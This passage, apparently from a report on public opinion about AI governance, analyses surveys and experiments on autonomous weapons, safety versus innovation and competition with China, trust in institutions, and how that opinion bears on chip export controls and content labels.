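This is fairly weak evidence that responsibility doesn't matter. With about 200 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than 10 points. The promise also gave people little reason to prefer one drone over the other, because the officers would answer for the strike whichever one the commander used. A better test would vary whether anyone answers for a strike by the autonomous drone and keep the rules for the piloted drone the same.

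A further survey of 1,037 Americans is stronger evidence that concern about responsibility has little influence. Of those surveyed, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to say who was morally responsible. Yet people who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who saw no difference. Few participants in the main experiment mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice.

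That contrasts with the 2020 Ipsos poll, where about half of opponents cited a lack of accountability. Ipsos gave opponents a list of reasons, and people can easily agree with a listed reason they hadn't relied on. A reason that people come up with on their own, or that changes their choice in an experiment, is more likely to be one they use.

### Dignity and the decision to kill

The best-known moral argument against autonomous weapons is that killing by algorithm treats a person as a data point. A soldier can see that someone is terrified or surrendering and hold fire, but a machine does not understand what death means to the person it targets. Critics reply that victims may not care what killed them, and that human soldiers often fall well short of this ideal.

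Moral convictions can't be randomly assigned, so Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka measured them. A month after the main experiment, they asked 836 of the same participants how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. They also described an autonomous machine for executing prisoners and asked whether it would violate the prisoners' dignity more seriously.

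People with higher combined scores on these three questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The researchers call this limited evidence, and part of the link may be circular. Agreeing that "Only humans should be allowed to kill other humans" is close to opposing autonomous weapons, so it is not surprising that people who agreed tended to choose the piloted drone.

Concern about dignity also mattered less when the piloted drone was riskier. On balance, participants seemed willing to set that concern aside if the autonomous drone would endanger fewer civilians.

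"Dignity", the philosophers' term, may be the wrong word for what bothers people about autonomous weapons. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between death by an autonomous drone and death by a piloted one, but 41% thought it was less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. Some participants in the main experiment raised moral objections without using the word, writing that killing must be done "by human hands" or that humans have compassion and computers don't.

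The researchers compared eight possible concerns in this survey, and three predicted which drone people chose: the risk of hitting the wrong target, the chance of completing the mission, and whether it was more ethical for a human or a program to kill. The analysis covered only about 160 people, so it could have missed weaker influences, but it suggests moral views matter even after allowing for beliefs about performance.

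### Military advantage and expert opinion

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also describe experiments by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, published in 2016. Horowitz found that opposition weakened substantially when autonomous weapons offered more military benefit than the alternatives. Most polls ask about the weapons without any context, so they may overstate how many people would object in a war where the weapons seemed useful.

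Telling people that experts see a benefit appears to change opinion less, though the best-known figures don't come from an experiment. In its autumn 2025 survey, described earlier, the Reagan Foundation asked half the respondents whether integrating more AI into American military systems was a good idea. It asked them again after giving them each of two pieces of information. The Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) gives the 2023 and 2025 results.

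| Information before the question | Good idea, 2023 | Good idea, 2025 | Bad idea, 2025 | Too soon to say, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 27% | 24% | 47% |
| Experts say AI can give an advantage over China | 29% | 38% | 20% | 39% |
| Policy often requires safeguards such as human oversight | 28% | 39% | 21% | 38% |

In 2025, most of the increase in support after the first statement came from people who had said it was too soon to tell. Only a few people stopped saying that more military AI was a bad idea.

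It also combined two messages, one about experts and one about China. In the experiment on AI and energy by Brodeur and colleagues, it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the information. If the same is true here, the message about China may have had more influence than the one about experts, but testing this would require showing the two messages to different groups.

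The effect of the safeguards is even harder to judge because the same people had already read about China, and the question included the words "knowing this" each time. Human oversight added only one point if they still had the advantage over China in mind, but 12 points to the original 27% if they disregarded it. Asking the questions in a random order would have helped settle this.

The question also wasn't about weapons that choose their own targets. "More integration of AI" could mean software for maintaining trucks, and the statement about safeguards described systems that humans oversee. The 11-point rise therefore doesn't measure how many people would change their minds about an autonomous weapon.

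Arguments about China may also become less persuasive as fear of China recedes. The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy*, which covers the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), reports that the share of Americans who name China as the greatest threat fell from 48% to 36% in a year, though China is still by far the most common answer. The survey also reports that the share with a great deal of confidence in the military has fallen to its lowest level since the survey began. People who worry less about China and trust the military less have less reason to welcome military AI.

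### Telling moral objections from doubts about performance

Asking people why they oppose autonomous weapons isn't enough to find out whether they would still object if the weapons were better. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) emphasises the moral objection that most opponents gave in the Ipsos poll, and ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) found something similar. When ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, surveyed 2,200 adults in March 2026, 46% strongly disagreed that AI weapons should "ever" be allowed to decide by themselves to kill someone in war, and another 11% somewhat disagreed.

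"Ever" sounds absolute, but people answering the question may not have imagined a case in which the human would kill more civilians. An experiment can present that case. A simple model shows what to look for:

appeal of the autonomous drone = b × (extra civilians the piloted drone would kill) − c

*b* is how much weight a person gives each civilian life, and *c* is how much they dislike leaving the decision to a machine. They prefer the autonomous drone when the piloted one would kill more than *c / b* extra civilians. For someone with a moderate dislike of autonomy, that threshold might be 5. Someone who cares only about outcomes has a *c* of zero and prefers the autonomous drone if it would save any civilians, while someone with an absolute moral rule against it would reject it however many it would save.

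| Extra civilians the piloted drone would kill | Cares only about outcomes | Moderate dislike of autonomy | Absolute moral rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either drone | Piloted | Piloted |
| 2 | Autonomous | Piloted | Piloted |
| 10 | Autonomous | Autonomous | Piloted |

Researchers can tell these people apart only if they vary the outcomes over a wide range. If a poll never mentions casualties, they can't distinguish the last two, and they may also confuse both with a person who cares only about outcomes but assumes that the machine makes more mistakes.

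In the drone experiment, about 87% of participants preferred the piloted drone even after reading that the risks were equal, so dislike of autonomy, or distrust of the figures, was very common. But it was weak for about half of all participants, since the share choosing the autonomous drone was 48 points higher when the piloted one was somewhat riskier. Another third or so preferred the piloted drone even when it was much riskier. These shares come from different groups, but they should be roughly comparable because the groups were random.

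The remaining third is the best estimate here of how many people firmly object on moral grounds, but it is probably too high. Some participants may not have believed that a computer could be more accurate. The researchers asked them to recall the percentages they had read, which doesn't show whether they believed them. Others may have expected the autonomous drone to fail in some way the story didn't mention. Asking participants what risk they actually expected after reading the figures would show how much of the resistance came from disbelief.

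*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted with 1,046 American adults in January 2023. The researchers randomly varied the type of weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the effectiveness of a military strike. Because every type of weapon appeared with every level of casualties, they could see whether people still disliked a weapon when it was expected to cause no more civilian casualties than another.

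Casualties had the largest influence, but the weapon mattered too. People liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and finally nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon to one that was more effective or killed fewer people. The list did not include autonomous weapons. Adding an autonomous drone and a piloted one would make it possible to estimate *c*. Comparing that estimate with those for cluster munitions or chemical weapons would show whether the public's dislike of autonomy comes close to an established taboo.

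### What follows for a treaty

In Gallup's survey, 48% opposed developing autonomous weapons when the question didn't mention other countries, and 32% did when it said other countries had developed them first. If a country gives up the weapons alone, its rivals may still develop them. A ban that also binds rivals is meant to prevent this, so we might expect it to keep support that a unilateral ban would lose.

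The benefit could be larger than those 16 points, because opposition might be higher than 48% if people knew that no other country was building the weapons. Gallup didn't ask about that case. The benefit could also be smaller if people doubt that rivals will comply. If half the public expected rivals to cheat and answered as if those countries already had the weapons, opposition would be around 40%. Cheating would be hard to rule out, since a piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical and differ only in their software.

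None of these experiments directly compares support for a reciprocal ban with support for a unilateral one. *AI on the Battlefield?* comes closest. News of other countries' weapons raised support for developing them, but competition from other countries didn't change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Some people may want their own country to build the weapons for now and give them up if everyone else does. Others may like the sound of "cooperation" without having a particular treaty in mind.

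In the University of Maryland's consultation survey, most respondents still wanted the United States to work for a treaty after reading that rivals might not sign. But the survey had no question on whether the country should obey the treaty if those rivals stayed out.

A direct test would need four groups of about 400 people each, which is usually enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. One group would consider a ban that applied only to the United States, and another a ban that also applied to its allies. The other two would consider a ban that applied to all the major powers, one with inspections and one without. If support rose only when the ban included inspections, that would suggest people care less about whether a rival agrees to a ban than about whether anyone can check the rival's weapons.

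Even a fully reciprocal ban might lose support if autonomous weapons became clearly more accurate. Reciprocity removes the fear of facing a better-armed enemy, but people may still object if they think the ban leads to more civilian deaths. For this reason, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka warn that limits on the weapons may be unsustainable in the long run. They advise campaigners to combine arguments about accidents with moral ones, because the former may work well now but fail later.

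Their warning may be too pessimistic. Participants chose between two drones for a single attack and were given precise figures, which are rarely available in real wars and which governments would dispute. A treaty also doesn't need a public that would never make an exception. Allison and colleagues note that nearly every country has joined the convention banning chemical weapons, yet the evidence that the public regards those weapons as taboo is mixed. Many people who say they hold the taboo turn out not to mean it.

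## What people choose when goals conflict

Most polls cover each rule in a separate question, so people can support chip controls, labels and a weapons treaty without giving anything up. In a few surveys, people have to choose between goals. They usually put safety ahead of innovation, but Americans divide more evenly when safety would mean falling behind other countries.

### The seven-country experiment

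The broadest evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, described earlier. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between proposals that differed in their goal, in who would write the rules and in whether the rules would be national or international. Each proposal's goal was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".

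Participants saw the sets of proposals on the workplace, policing and warfare in random order. Before each set, they read a short text about benefits and risks, such as battlefield advantage in the text on warfare. This gave them something concrete to consider when comparing the rather abstract proposals.

People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred government authorities to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

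People's preference for safety was about equally strong for the workplace, policing and warfare. They favoured governments over firms for policing and warfare but had no clear preference between the two for the workplace, perhaps because firms are the ones using AI there. Their preference for international rules was modest for the workplace and policing and strongest for warfare, where one country's choices most obviously affect others.

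### How strong the preferences are

Each goal appeared in half of the proposals, and people had to choose one proposal from each pair. A 12-point gap therefore means people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%.

Those rates are marginal means, so they understate the preference by including pairs in which both proposals had the same goal. The survey paired each of the eight proposals only with the other seven, three of which shared its goal, so about 43% of pairs had matching goals.

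Lundgren and Tallberg report the 43% but don't calculate how often safety won in the remaining pairs. Their figures make it possible to estimate this rate, *w*:

0.56 = 0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × *w*

People chose the proposal aimed at safety in about 61% of the pairs in which the two proposals had different goals. The same share can be calculated for the other features.

| Preferred option | Gap in points | Chosen overall | Chosen when the proposals differed on this feature |
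|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 12 | 56% | 61% |
| Government over technology firms | about 3 | 51.5% | 53% |
| International over national rules | about 3 | 51.5% | 53% |

The last two preferences are close to an even split, and safety outweighed the two combined. If the three effects add up, which the researchers found to be a reasonable approximation, a safety rule written by technology firms for one country would win about 53% of the time, and an innovation rule written by governments for the whole world would win about 47%.

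Careless answers probably make all these preferences look weaker than they are. People chose the first proposal 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered more than who would write the rule. Because the computer assigned features at random, this habit doesn't favour any of them, but it pulls every result towards 50%. Only 61% of participants passed the attention check, and their preferences were slightly stronger than the full sample's.

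The preference for government also changed as people saw more proposals. Compared with the first set, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. The average gap was only about 3 points, so the gap in the first set was probably less than 1 point. People may have worked out what they thought as they went along, or settled on a simple rule to get through the remaining pairs. Either way, few seem to have started with a firm view about who should regulate AI.

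When participants rated the proposals separately, even the less popular features averaged above the middle of the scale, so most people who chose safety would probably have accepted a rule that favored innovation too.

### Differences between countries

Respondents in all seven countries favored safety overall, by the largest margins in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. The margins in India and China were smaller, and China's could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Yet Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, with an average score of 5.59 out of 7. A person can support regulating AI and also want the regulation to help the industry grow.

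| | Who should write the rules | Where the rules should apply |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Technology firms, slightly | Internationally |
| China | Government | Nationally |
| Germany | Government | Internationally |
| India | No clear preference | Internationally |
| South Africa | No clear preference | Internationally |
| United Kingdom | Government | Internationally |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

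The only countries where people didn't favour international rules were the two that lead in AI. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental policy, where people's preferences also reflect their country's competitive position. Brazilians have little to lose from an international rule and may see it as the only way to influence American and Chinese companies, while Americans may see it as a limit on an industry their country leads.

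That explanation is plausible but hard to test with only seven countries. Trust in one's own government could matter as much as a country's position in AI. The preference for government over firms was largest in China, and people who want their own government to write the rules have some reason to want national ones.

The warfare result also pools all seven countries, so strong support in five could hide indifference in the other two. It therefore isn't evidence that people in the United States or China prefer an international rule on military AI, even though such a rule would most need to bind those countries' armies.

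The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly. People who generally favoured international cooperation were more supportive of international rules for AI. Left-right ideology made no difference to any of the three choices. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs were less inclined than others to put safety ahead of innovation, and more inclined to want governments to write the rules.

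### What the experiment leaves out

None of the proposals named a specific policy, and none mentioned chip exports or labels on AI-generated content. A participant who chose an international safety rule for warfare may have been thinking of a treaty on autonomous weapons, better testing of targeting software, or protection for a country's own soldiers.

The proposals also listed no downsides. Choosing safety meant giving up a rule to promote innovation, but respondents did not read that prices would rise, jobs would move abroad or another country would take the lead. "Innovation" is also vaguer than "people's safety against AI harms", which refers to people and to what they need protection from. The introductory texts described benefits and risks at similar length to correct for this, but the phrases in the proposals still differ.

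So the experiment is good evidence of how people rank three broad principles, but it can't show how much they would give up for the first. American pollsters have tried to find out by including a trade-off in their questions.

### Safety against innovation, speed and China

American polls that put safety against innovation in a single question produce much larger majorities than the conjoint experiment. In *Trump and AI*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September 2026, 76% said they prioritised safety on AI and 12% said innovation. Even Republicans chose safety by 73% to 18%. The majorities are larger partly because these voters had a single choice to consider, while participants in the experiment weighed three features at once, and partly because people can state a priority without committing to a rule.

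Most Americans seem willing to accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

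Many people see slower AI development as a benefit, so a question that pairs more safety with a slower pace offers them two things they want. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late September poll of 2,140 randomly selected adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

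Falling behind China is a more serious consequence. A Politico poll published in mid-September found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and possibly falling behind other countries. Many people, particularly Trump voters, also prioritized keeping the lead. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers the same poll, but its headline overstates the result. People can think a disaster is possible without being terrified of it, and the split over slowing down suggests that many of them are not terrified.

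Other polls that mention China have found that most people favour safety. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, about 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to AI development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the Change Research poll of April 2026, most voters preferred stricter rules even if that might mean giving up the lead.

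| Poll | What people would give up for safety | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Putting innovation first | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Some speed | 86% for safety standards, 9% against |
| Balara, December 2025 | Rapid progress meant to stay ahead | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Potentially the lead over China | A majority for stricter rules |
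| Goddard, September 2026 | Potentially falling behind other countries | Split |

### Why the same public gives different answers

These results can occur without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 45% of the public would always put safety first, 35% would accept slower progress but not a Chinese lead, and 20% would always choose speed. Asked about slower progress, 80% would favour safety. Asked about losing to China, 45% would. Both results would be accurate, but neither would be the public's "real" view of safety, because the middle group has a consistent position that can't be seen from a single question.

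The wording of the Fox News question probably kept most of that middle group on the side of safety. It presented rapid development as a way to stay ahead of China but didn't link a careful approach to falling behind, so a voter could choose care and still expect the United States to keep its lead. The Politico question ruled that out by pairing a careful approach with falling behind.

The difference between the Politico and Change Research results is harder to explain. Change Research asked about stricter rules, and people may think that companies can follow strict rules without slowing down much. The Politico poll asked directly about slowing down, and it came out during a public argument about that. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown and President Trump had rejected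 the idea because of China. Some of Trump's supporters may have been following his lead.

Someone who fears AI could still oppose slowing down if they expect China to build the same systems a year later. This would be strategic necessity, the same motive suggested earlier for accepting military AI. Someone equally worried who thinks the danger comes mainly from reckless American companies would support slowing down. Asking both people to suppose that China had also agreed to slow down would distinguish them, much as the earlier experiments on autonomous weapons varied what other countries were doing.

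The alternatives on offer can change a poll's result as much as what people are asked to give up. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no AI rules; 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow it. When the second option included safety and other requirements, and the ban was worded identically, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated data centre. Many people who seemed to want no data centre had been choosing the less bad of two options. Similarly, some of the people who reject a slowdown in favour of staying ahead of China might prefer a third option if a poll included one.

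Polls about the US lead over China in AI also rest on an assumption that few Americans share. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults that June, only 12% thought the United States was more advanced in developing AI than China, while 36% thought China was ahead, 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Most people answering a question about "giving up the lead" are therefore weighing the loss of something they don't believe, or don't know, their country has. It isn't clear how this affects their answers. People who think China is already ahead might feel there is nothing left to lose, or that the United States must not slow down.

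### How much the lead matters to people

Most Americans say they want their country to lead in AI when they aren't asked to weigh that against other goals. RAND's spring 2025 survey of 2,000 adults found that 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. A year later, Pew Research Center found that 43% thought it extremely or very important and another 34% thought it somewhat important. That totals 77%, so the two surveys disagree less than the 72% and 43% figures suggest. Views differed widely by age, with 56% of people aged 65 and over calling leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

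Many people who want to lead also want oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% of respondents to the RAND survey rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. At least half of the respondents must therefore have rated both leadership and oversight highly. They were not asked which they would give up.

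Separate ratings give a rough idea of how Americans rank these goals. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents didn't have to choose between the goals, so this shows only that more people feel strongly about human control. But the result fits the conjoint experiment and suggests that a typical American would give up some competitiveness if the question made clear that human control depended on it.

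Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and innovation, but that their views differed more on competing with other countries. Ideology may have made no difference in the seven-country experiment because the experiment never mentioned a rival country. The researchers also measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which don't capture how people feel about China or Trump.

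### National and international authority

Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules in the conjoint experiment, but in several other surveys they favoured international cooperation. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% opposed it. Gallup found in 2025 that majorities favoured developing AI together with other countries.

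These results can all be right. A person can support coordination with allies without giving up national rules, but the experiment made people choose between the two. The word "international" might also make Americans think of the United Nations or an agreement with China, and some could reject both of those but support writing standards with Britain and Japan.

Sargent and colleagues asked a question closer to a forced choice: whom would people trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems? The options were the U.S. government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and none of the above.

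"None of the above" was the most common answer. The researchers treat it as giving no opinion, but it could equally mean that people considered every option and trusted none of them. A separate "not sure" option would have distinguished the two. Among people who chose a type of organisation, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, and the U.S. government and private firms had moderate support.

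These choices also varied with people's other opinions. Each extra point that people gave to the importance of monitoring AI was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the U.S. government and about 11% higher odds of choosing private firms. These correlations hold age, sex and income constant.

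Sargent and colleagues conclude that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans will accept governance by institutions outside the United States. Their figures support this only weakly, because people who worried about China were more likely to choose American organisations but not clearly less likely to choose a multinational partnership. The question was also about who should run the systems, not who should write the rules for them. Someone might want American companies to operate AI under rules that many countries had agreed.

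### Whom people trust to make the rules

Zhang and Dafoe found that in 2018, 41% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in technology companies to manage AI in the public's interest, compared with 26% for the federal government. To develop AI, Americans most trusted university researchers (50%) and the U.S. military (49%).

Trust in AI companies is low. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of these companies, and 74% had little or none. Gallup found in 2026 that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. Trust fell especially sharply among younger adults.

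The 41% and 24% figures come from different questions, so they don't by themselves show a decline. "Tech companies" is a broad category, and some people in 2018 might have answered with a phone they liked in mind. Zhang and Dafoe found that people trusted each large company they named less than "tech companies" in general, and more than four in ten had no confidence at all in Facebook. Asking about the leaders of AI companies is closer to asking about particular firms, so that question would probably have produced a figure below 41% even in 2018.

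The public distrusts the companies but doesn't much trust politicians to handle AI either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more and 39% trusted neither, according to Labow. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI.

People would still rather have the government in charge than the industry. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% of likely voters preferred safety standards led by the government and 24% preferred ones led by companies. That 38-point margin is far larger than the 3-point gap between governments and firms in the seven-country experiment. But the experiment included countries where people had no preference or leaned towards firms, and its participants were also considering other features. The institute's position on regulation may also have influenced how it worded the question.

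People can want government rules without trusting the government if they trust someone else less. Zhang and Dafoe cite research in which people who trusted others less supported government regulation more, even where they thought the government was corrupt. A later study they cite suggests that support depends on whether people trust the government more than they trust big companies. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between a person's trust in government and their support for regulating AI.

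Poll questions can make a choice easier by describing one option unattractively. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a poll of 1,502 registered voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Few people would choose the billionaires, and "the public" could decide through Congress, a regulator or a referendum, so the result is weak evidence of which institution voters want.

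Scientific bodies rank near the top whenever surveys include them as an option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should determine how AI with expert-level or superhuman abilities develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations were the top three choices, and technology companies came fourth. An independent scientific or ethics board was the most popular choice in the ITIF survey, but only 22% chose it. People may like these bodies partly because they have never seen one make an unpopular decision. Respondents were not told who would appoint the scientists, or whether a government or a company would have to obey them.

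## From public support to policy

Each of the three policies has majority support in some surveys, but by early December 2026 governments had treated them very differently. Labelling requirements had taken effect in the European Union, China and California. The United States restricted chip exports through regulations, and Congress was considering a bill to put tougher controls into law. On autonomous weapons, governments had agreed only to spend two more years drafting a text that may not be legally binding.

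Levels of support don't explain this. A weapons treaty polls about as well as labels, and better than most limits on chip sales.

### How opinion reaches a government

Elections are the most familiar way that public support can influence policy. A politician who ignores a majority loses the votes only of people who care enough about the issue to switch candidates. Suppose 70% of voters favour a rule and 1% of them would switch over it, while 10% oppose the rule and 10% of those would switch. A candidate who backs the rule gains 0.7% of voters and loses 1%, even though supporters outnumber opponents by seven to one.

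In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with the law on 39 policies across the American states. The law matched the majority view only about half the time, and how prominent the issue was had one of the strongest influences on whether it did.

Public opinion can also matter by leaving leaders free to choose. In 1961 the political scientist V. O. Key described a "permissive" consensus, in which most people would accept a policy without demanding it. Leaders can then adopt the policy, delay it or choose a milder version. Acceptability surveys measure this freedom fairly well. In the American Compass poll, 58% of voters wanted no AI chips sold to China, 33% would sell only older ones and 9% wanted to sell the newest, so a president could choose either a full ban or a ban on newer chips with only that 9%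 preferring no ban.

Organised groups use polls too. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about three chip bills in June 2026, and by mid-July members of Congress were moving to add all three to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The timing doesn't show that the poll persuaded anyone. Legislators who already like a bill can use a favourable poll to reassure nervous colleagues, which probably happens more often than a poll changing a legislator's mind.

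Some rules only work if ordinary people follow them. Most social media platforms rely heavily on users to declare AI-generated posts, so people who support labels but post AI-generated images without declaring them make the rule less effective. Public approval matters much less for enforcing chip controls, because the people who have to comply are exporters and their customers.

### How much AI matters to voters

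In September 2026, 64% of 1,074 likely American voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, and 26% preferred to leave it to the free market, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. Support had been 61% in March, a small enough difference that it could be due to chance. Democrats had a clear advantage over Republicans on the issue.

A party's advantage on an issue wins it few votes if people are voting on other issues. These figures show what voters want and which party they prefer on AI, but not whether AI matters more to them than prices, health care or immigration. Pollsters usually measure that by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. A list that included AI would remind people of it and make it look more important to voters than it is.

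Indirect evidence suggests that few people base their vote on these three policies. A third of Americans were unsure about chip export limits in 2025, and more than half had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic when ITIF polled them. The title of a 2026 paper by Battiston, Boffa and colleagues calls AI "not a salient issue".

The Human Artistry Campaign disagrees. The coalition called AI guardrails and copyright "a vote-moving issue" in its report on a poll it commissioned, as Jones reported. But strong feelings in a poll are weak evidence that an issue changes votes. A conjoint experiment would test this better by asking people to choose between invented candidates who differ on AI, taxes, abortion and party. If a candidate's position on labels changed the result by half a point and their position on taxes changed it by ten, politicians could safely ignore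 labels.

### What should happen to support after a rule is adopted

Even if voters care about a rule, their support for more of it may not last once the rule exists. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 article. A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room is warm enough. In the same way, people call for more of a policy when the government is doing less than they want:

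relative preference = preferred policy − current policy

A positive value means someone wants more of the policy, and a negative value means they want less. Suppose the strictness of chip controls runs from 0 to 10 and the public consists of five equal groups.

| Preferred strictness | Current policy at 3 | Current policy at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1, wants looser rules | −5, wants looser rules |
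| 4 | +1, wants stricter rules | −3, wants looser rules |
| 6 | +3, wants stricter rules | −1, wants looser rules |
| 8 | +5, wants stricter rules | +1, wants stricter rules |
| 10 | +7, wants stricter rules | +3, wants stricter rules |
| **Share wanting stricter rules** | **80%** | **40%** |

The share who want stricter rules falls by half because the public has got much of what it wanted. Nobody has changed their mind, although a newspaper might report the fall as a backlash.

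The preferred policy can change too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local elected officials from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Congress passed no comprehensive AI law between the surveys, so under the thermostat model most of that rise would count as a change in what the officials wanted. The researchers say they can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT.

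The model applies best to questions that ask whether policy should be stricter, looser or about the same. Most polls on the three policies instead ask whether people favour a rule, and support for a rule can rise after it takes effect. Stockholm's congestion charge was unpopular before a trial in 2006. The city's residents voted to keep it that September, though many presumably still didn't want a higher charge.

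People also have to notice that policy has changed. They are most likely to notice labels, which appear on the screen. If labels become common in Europe, demand for more of them should fall, and a pollster could check by repeating the Eurobarometer question in which 38% picked clear labels as a priority. Chip controls are so obscure that a new law might barely affect demand for stricter ones. For autonomous weapons, the model predicts that demand for limits will rise if armies give machines more freedom to choose targets while governments only discuss limits, because current policy will then be looser.

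### Chip controls in Congress

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican published the text of the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the bill includes a version of the MATCH Act. It also adopts the main aims of the other two chip bills, giving Congress power over exports of advanced chips, as in the AI OVERWATCH Act, and placing new duties on companies to track their chips, as in the Chip Security Act. The House could vote that week. As of 9 December none of these provisions was law, and the Commerce Department's licensing rules still applied.

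Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Officials already refuse licences for the most powerful Blackwell chips by default, and a November rule already covers much remote access. The bill would therefore mainly reduce the administration's freedom to change its policy. Officials can now rewrite a licensing policy in weeks, as they did to make sales of the H200 possible, but they would need Congress to repeal a statute.

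Public opinion seems to have made it politically safe for Congress to support the chip measures without forcing it to act. Voters backed all three bills by large margins in June, before the Nvidia scandal. The measures gained momentum after the scandal, when lawmakers began to scrutinise China's access to American chips. The text appeared five weeks after the midterm elections and almost two years before the next election. Lawmakers may still have worried about how a vote against the measures would look in a later campaign, particularly with Nvidia in the news.

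Most members will never vote on the chip measures separately. The measures are part of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages and also contains acts on water projects and forests. In July the House passed an earlier version by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Neither that vote nor the next one can show how many members support chip controls.

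Industry opposition may have weakened the measures, though it hasn't stopped them. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, the former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) argued for a "clean" defence bill, without such additions, to avoid harming the AI chip industry. McGuire says the version of the MATCH Act in the bill is softer than the original. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version of that act a House committee approved in March had longer deadlines than the May 2025 version, and assumes that pressure from chip companies was the reason.

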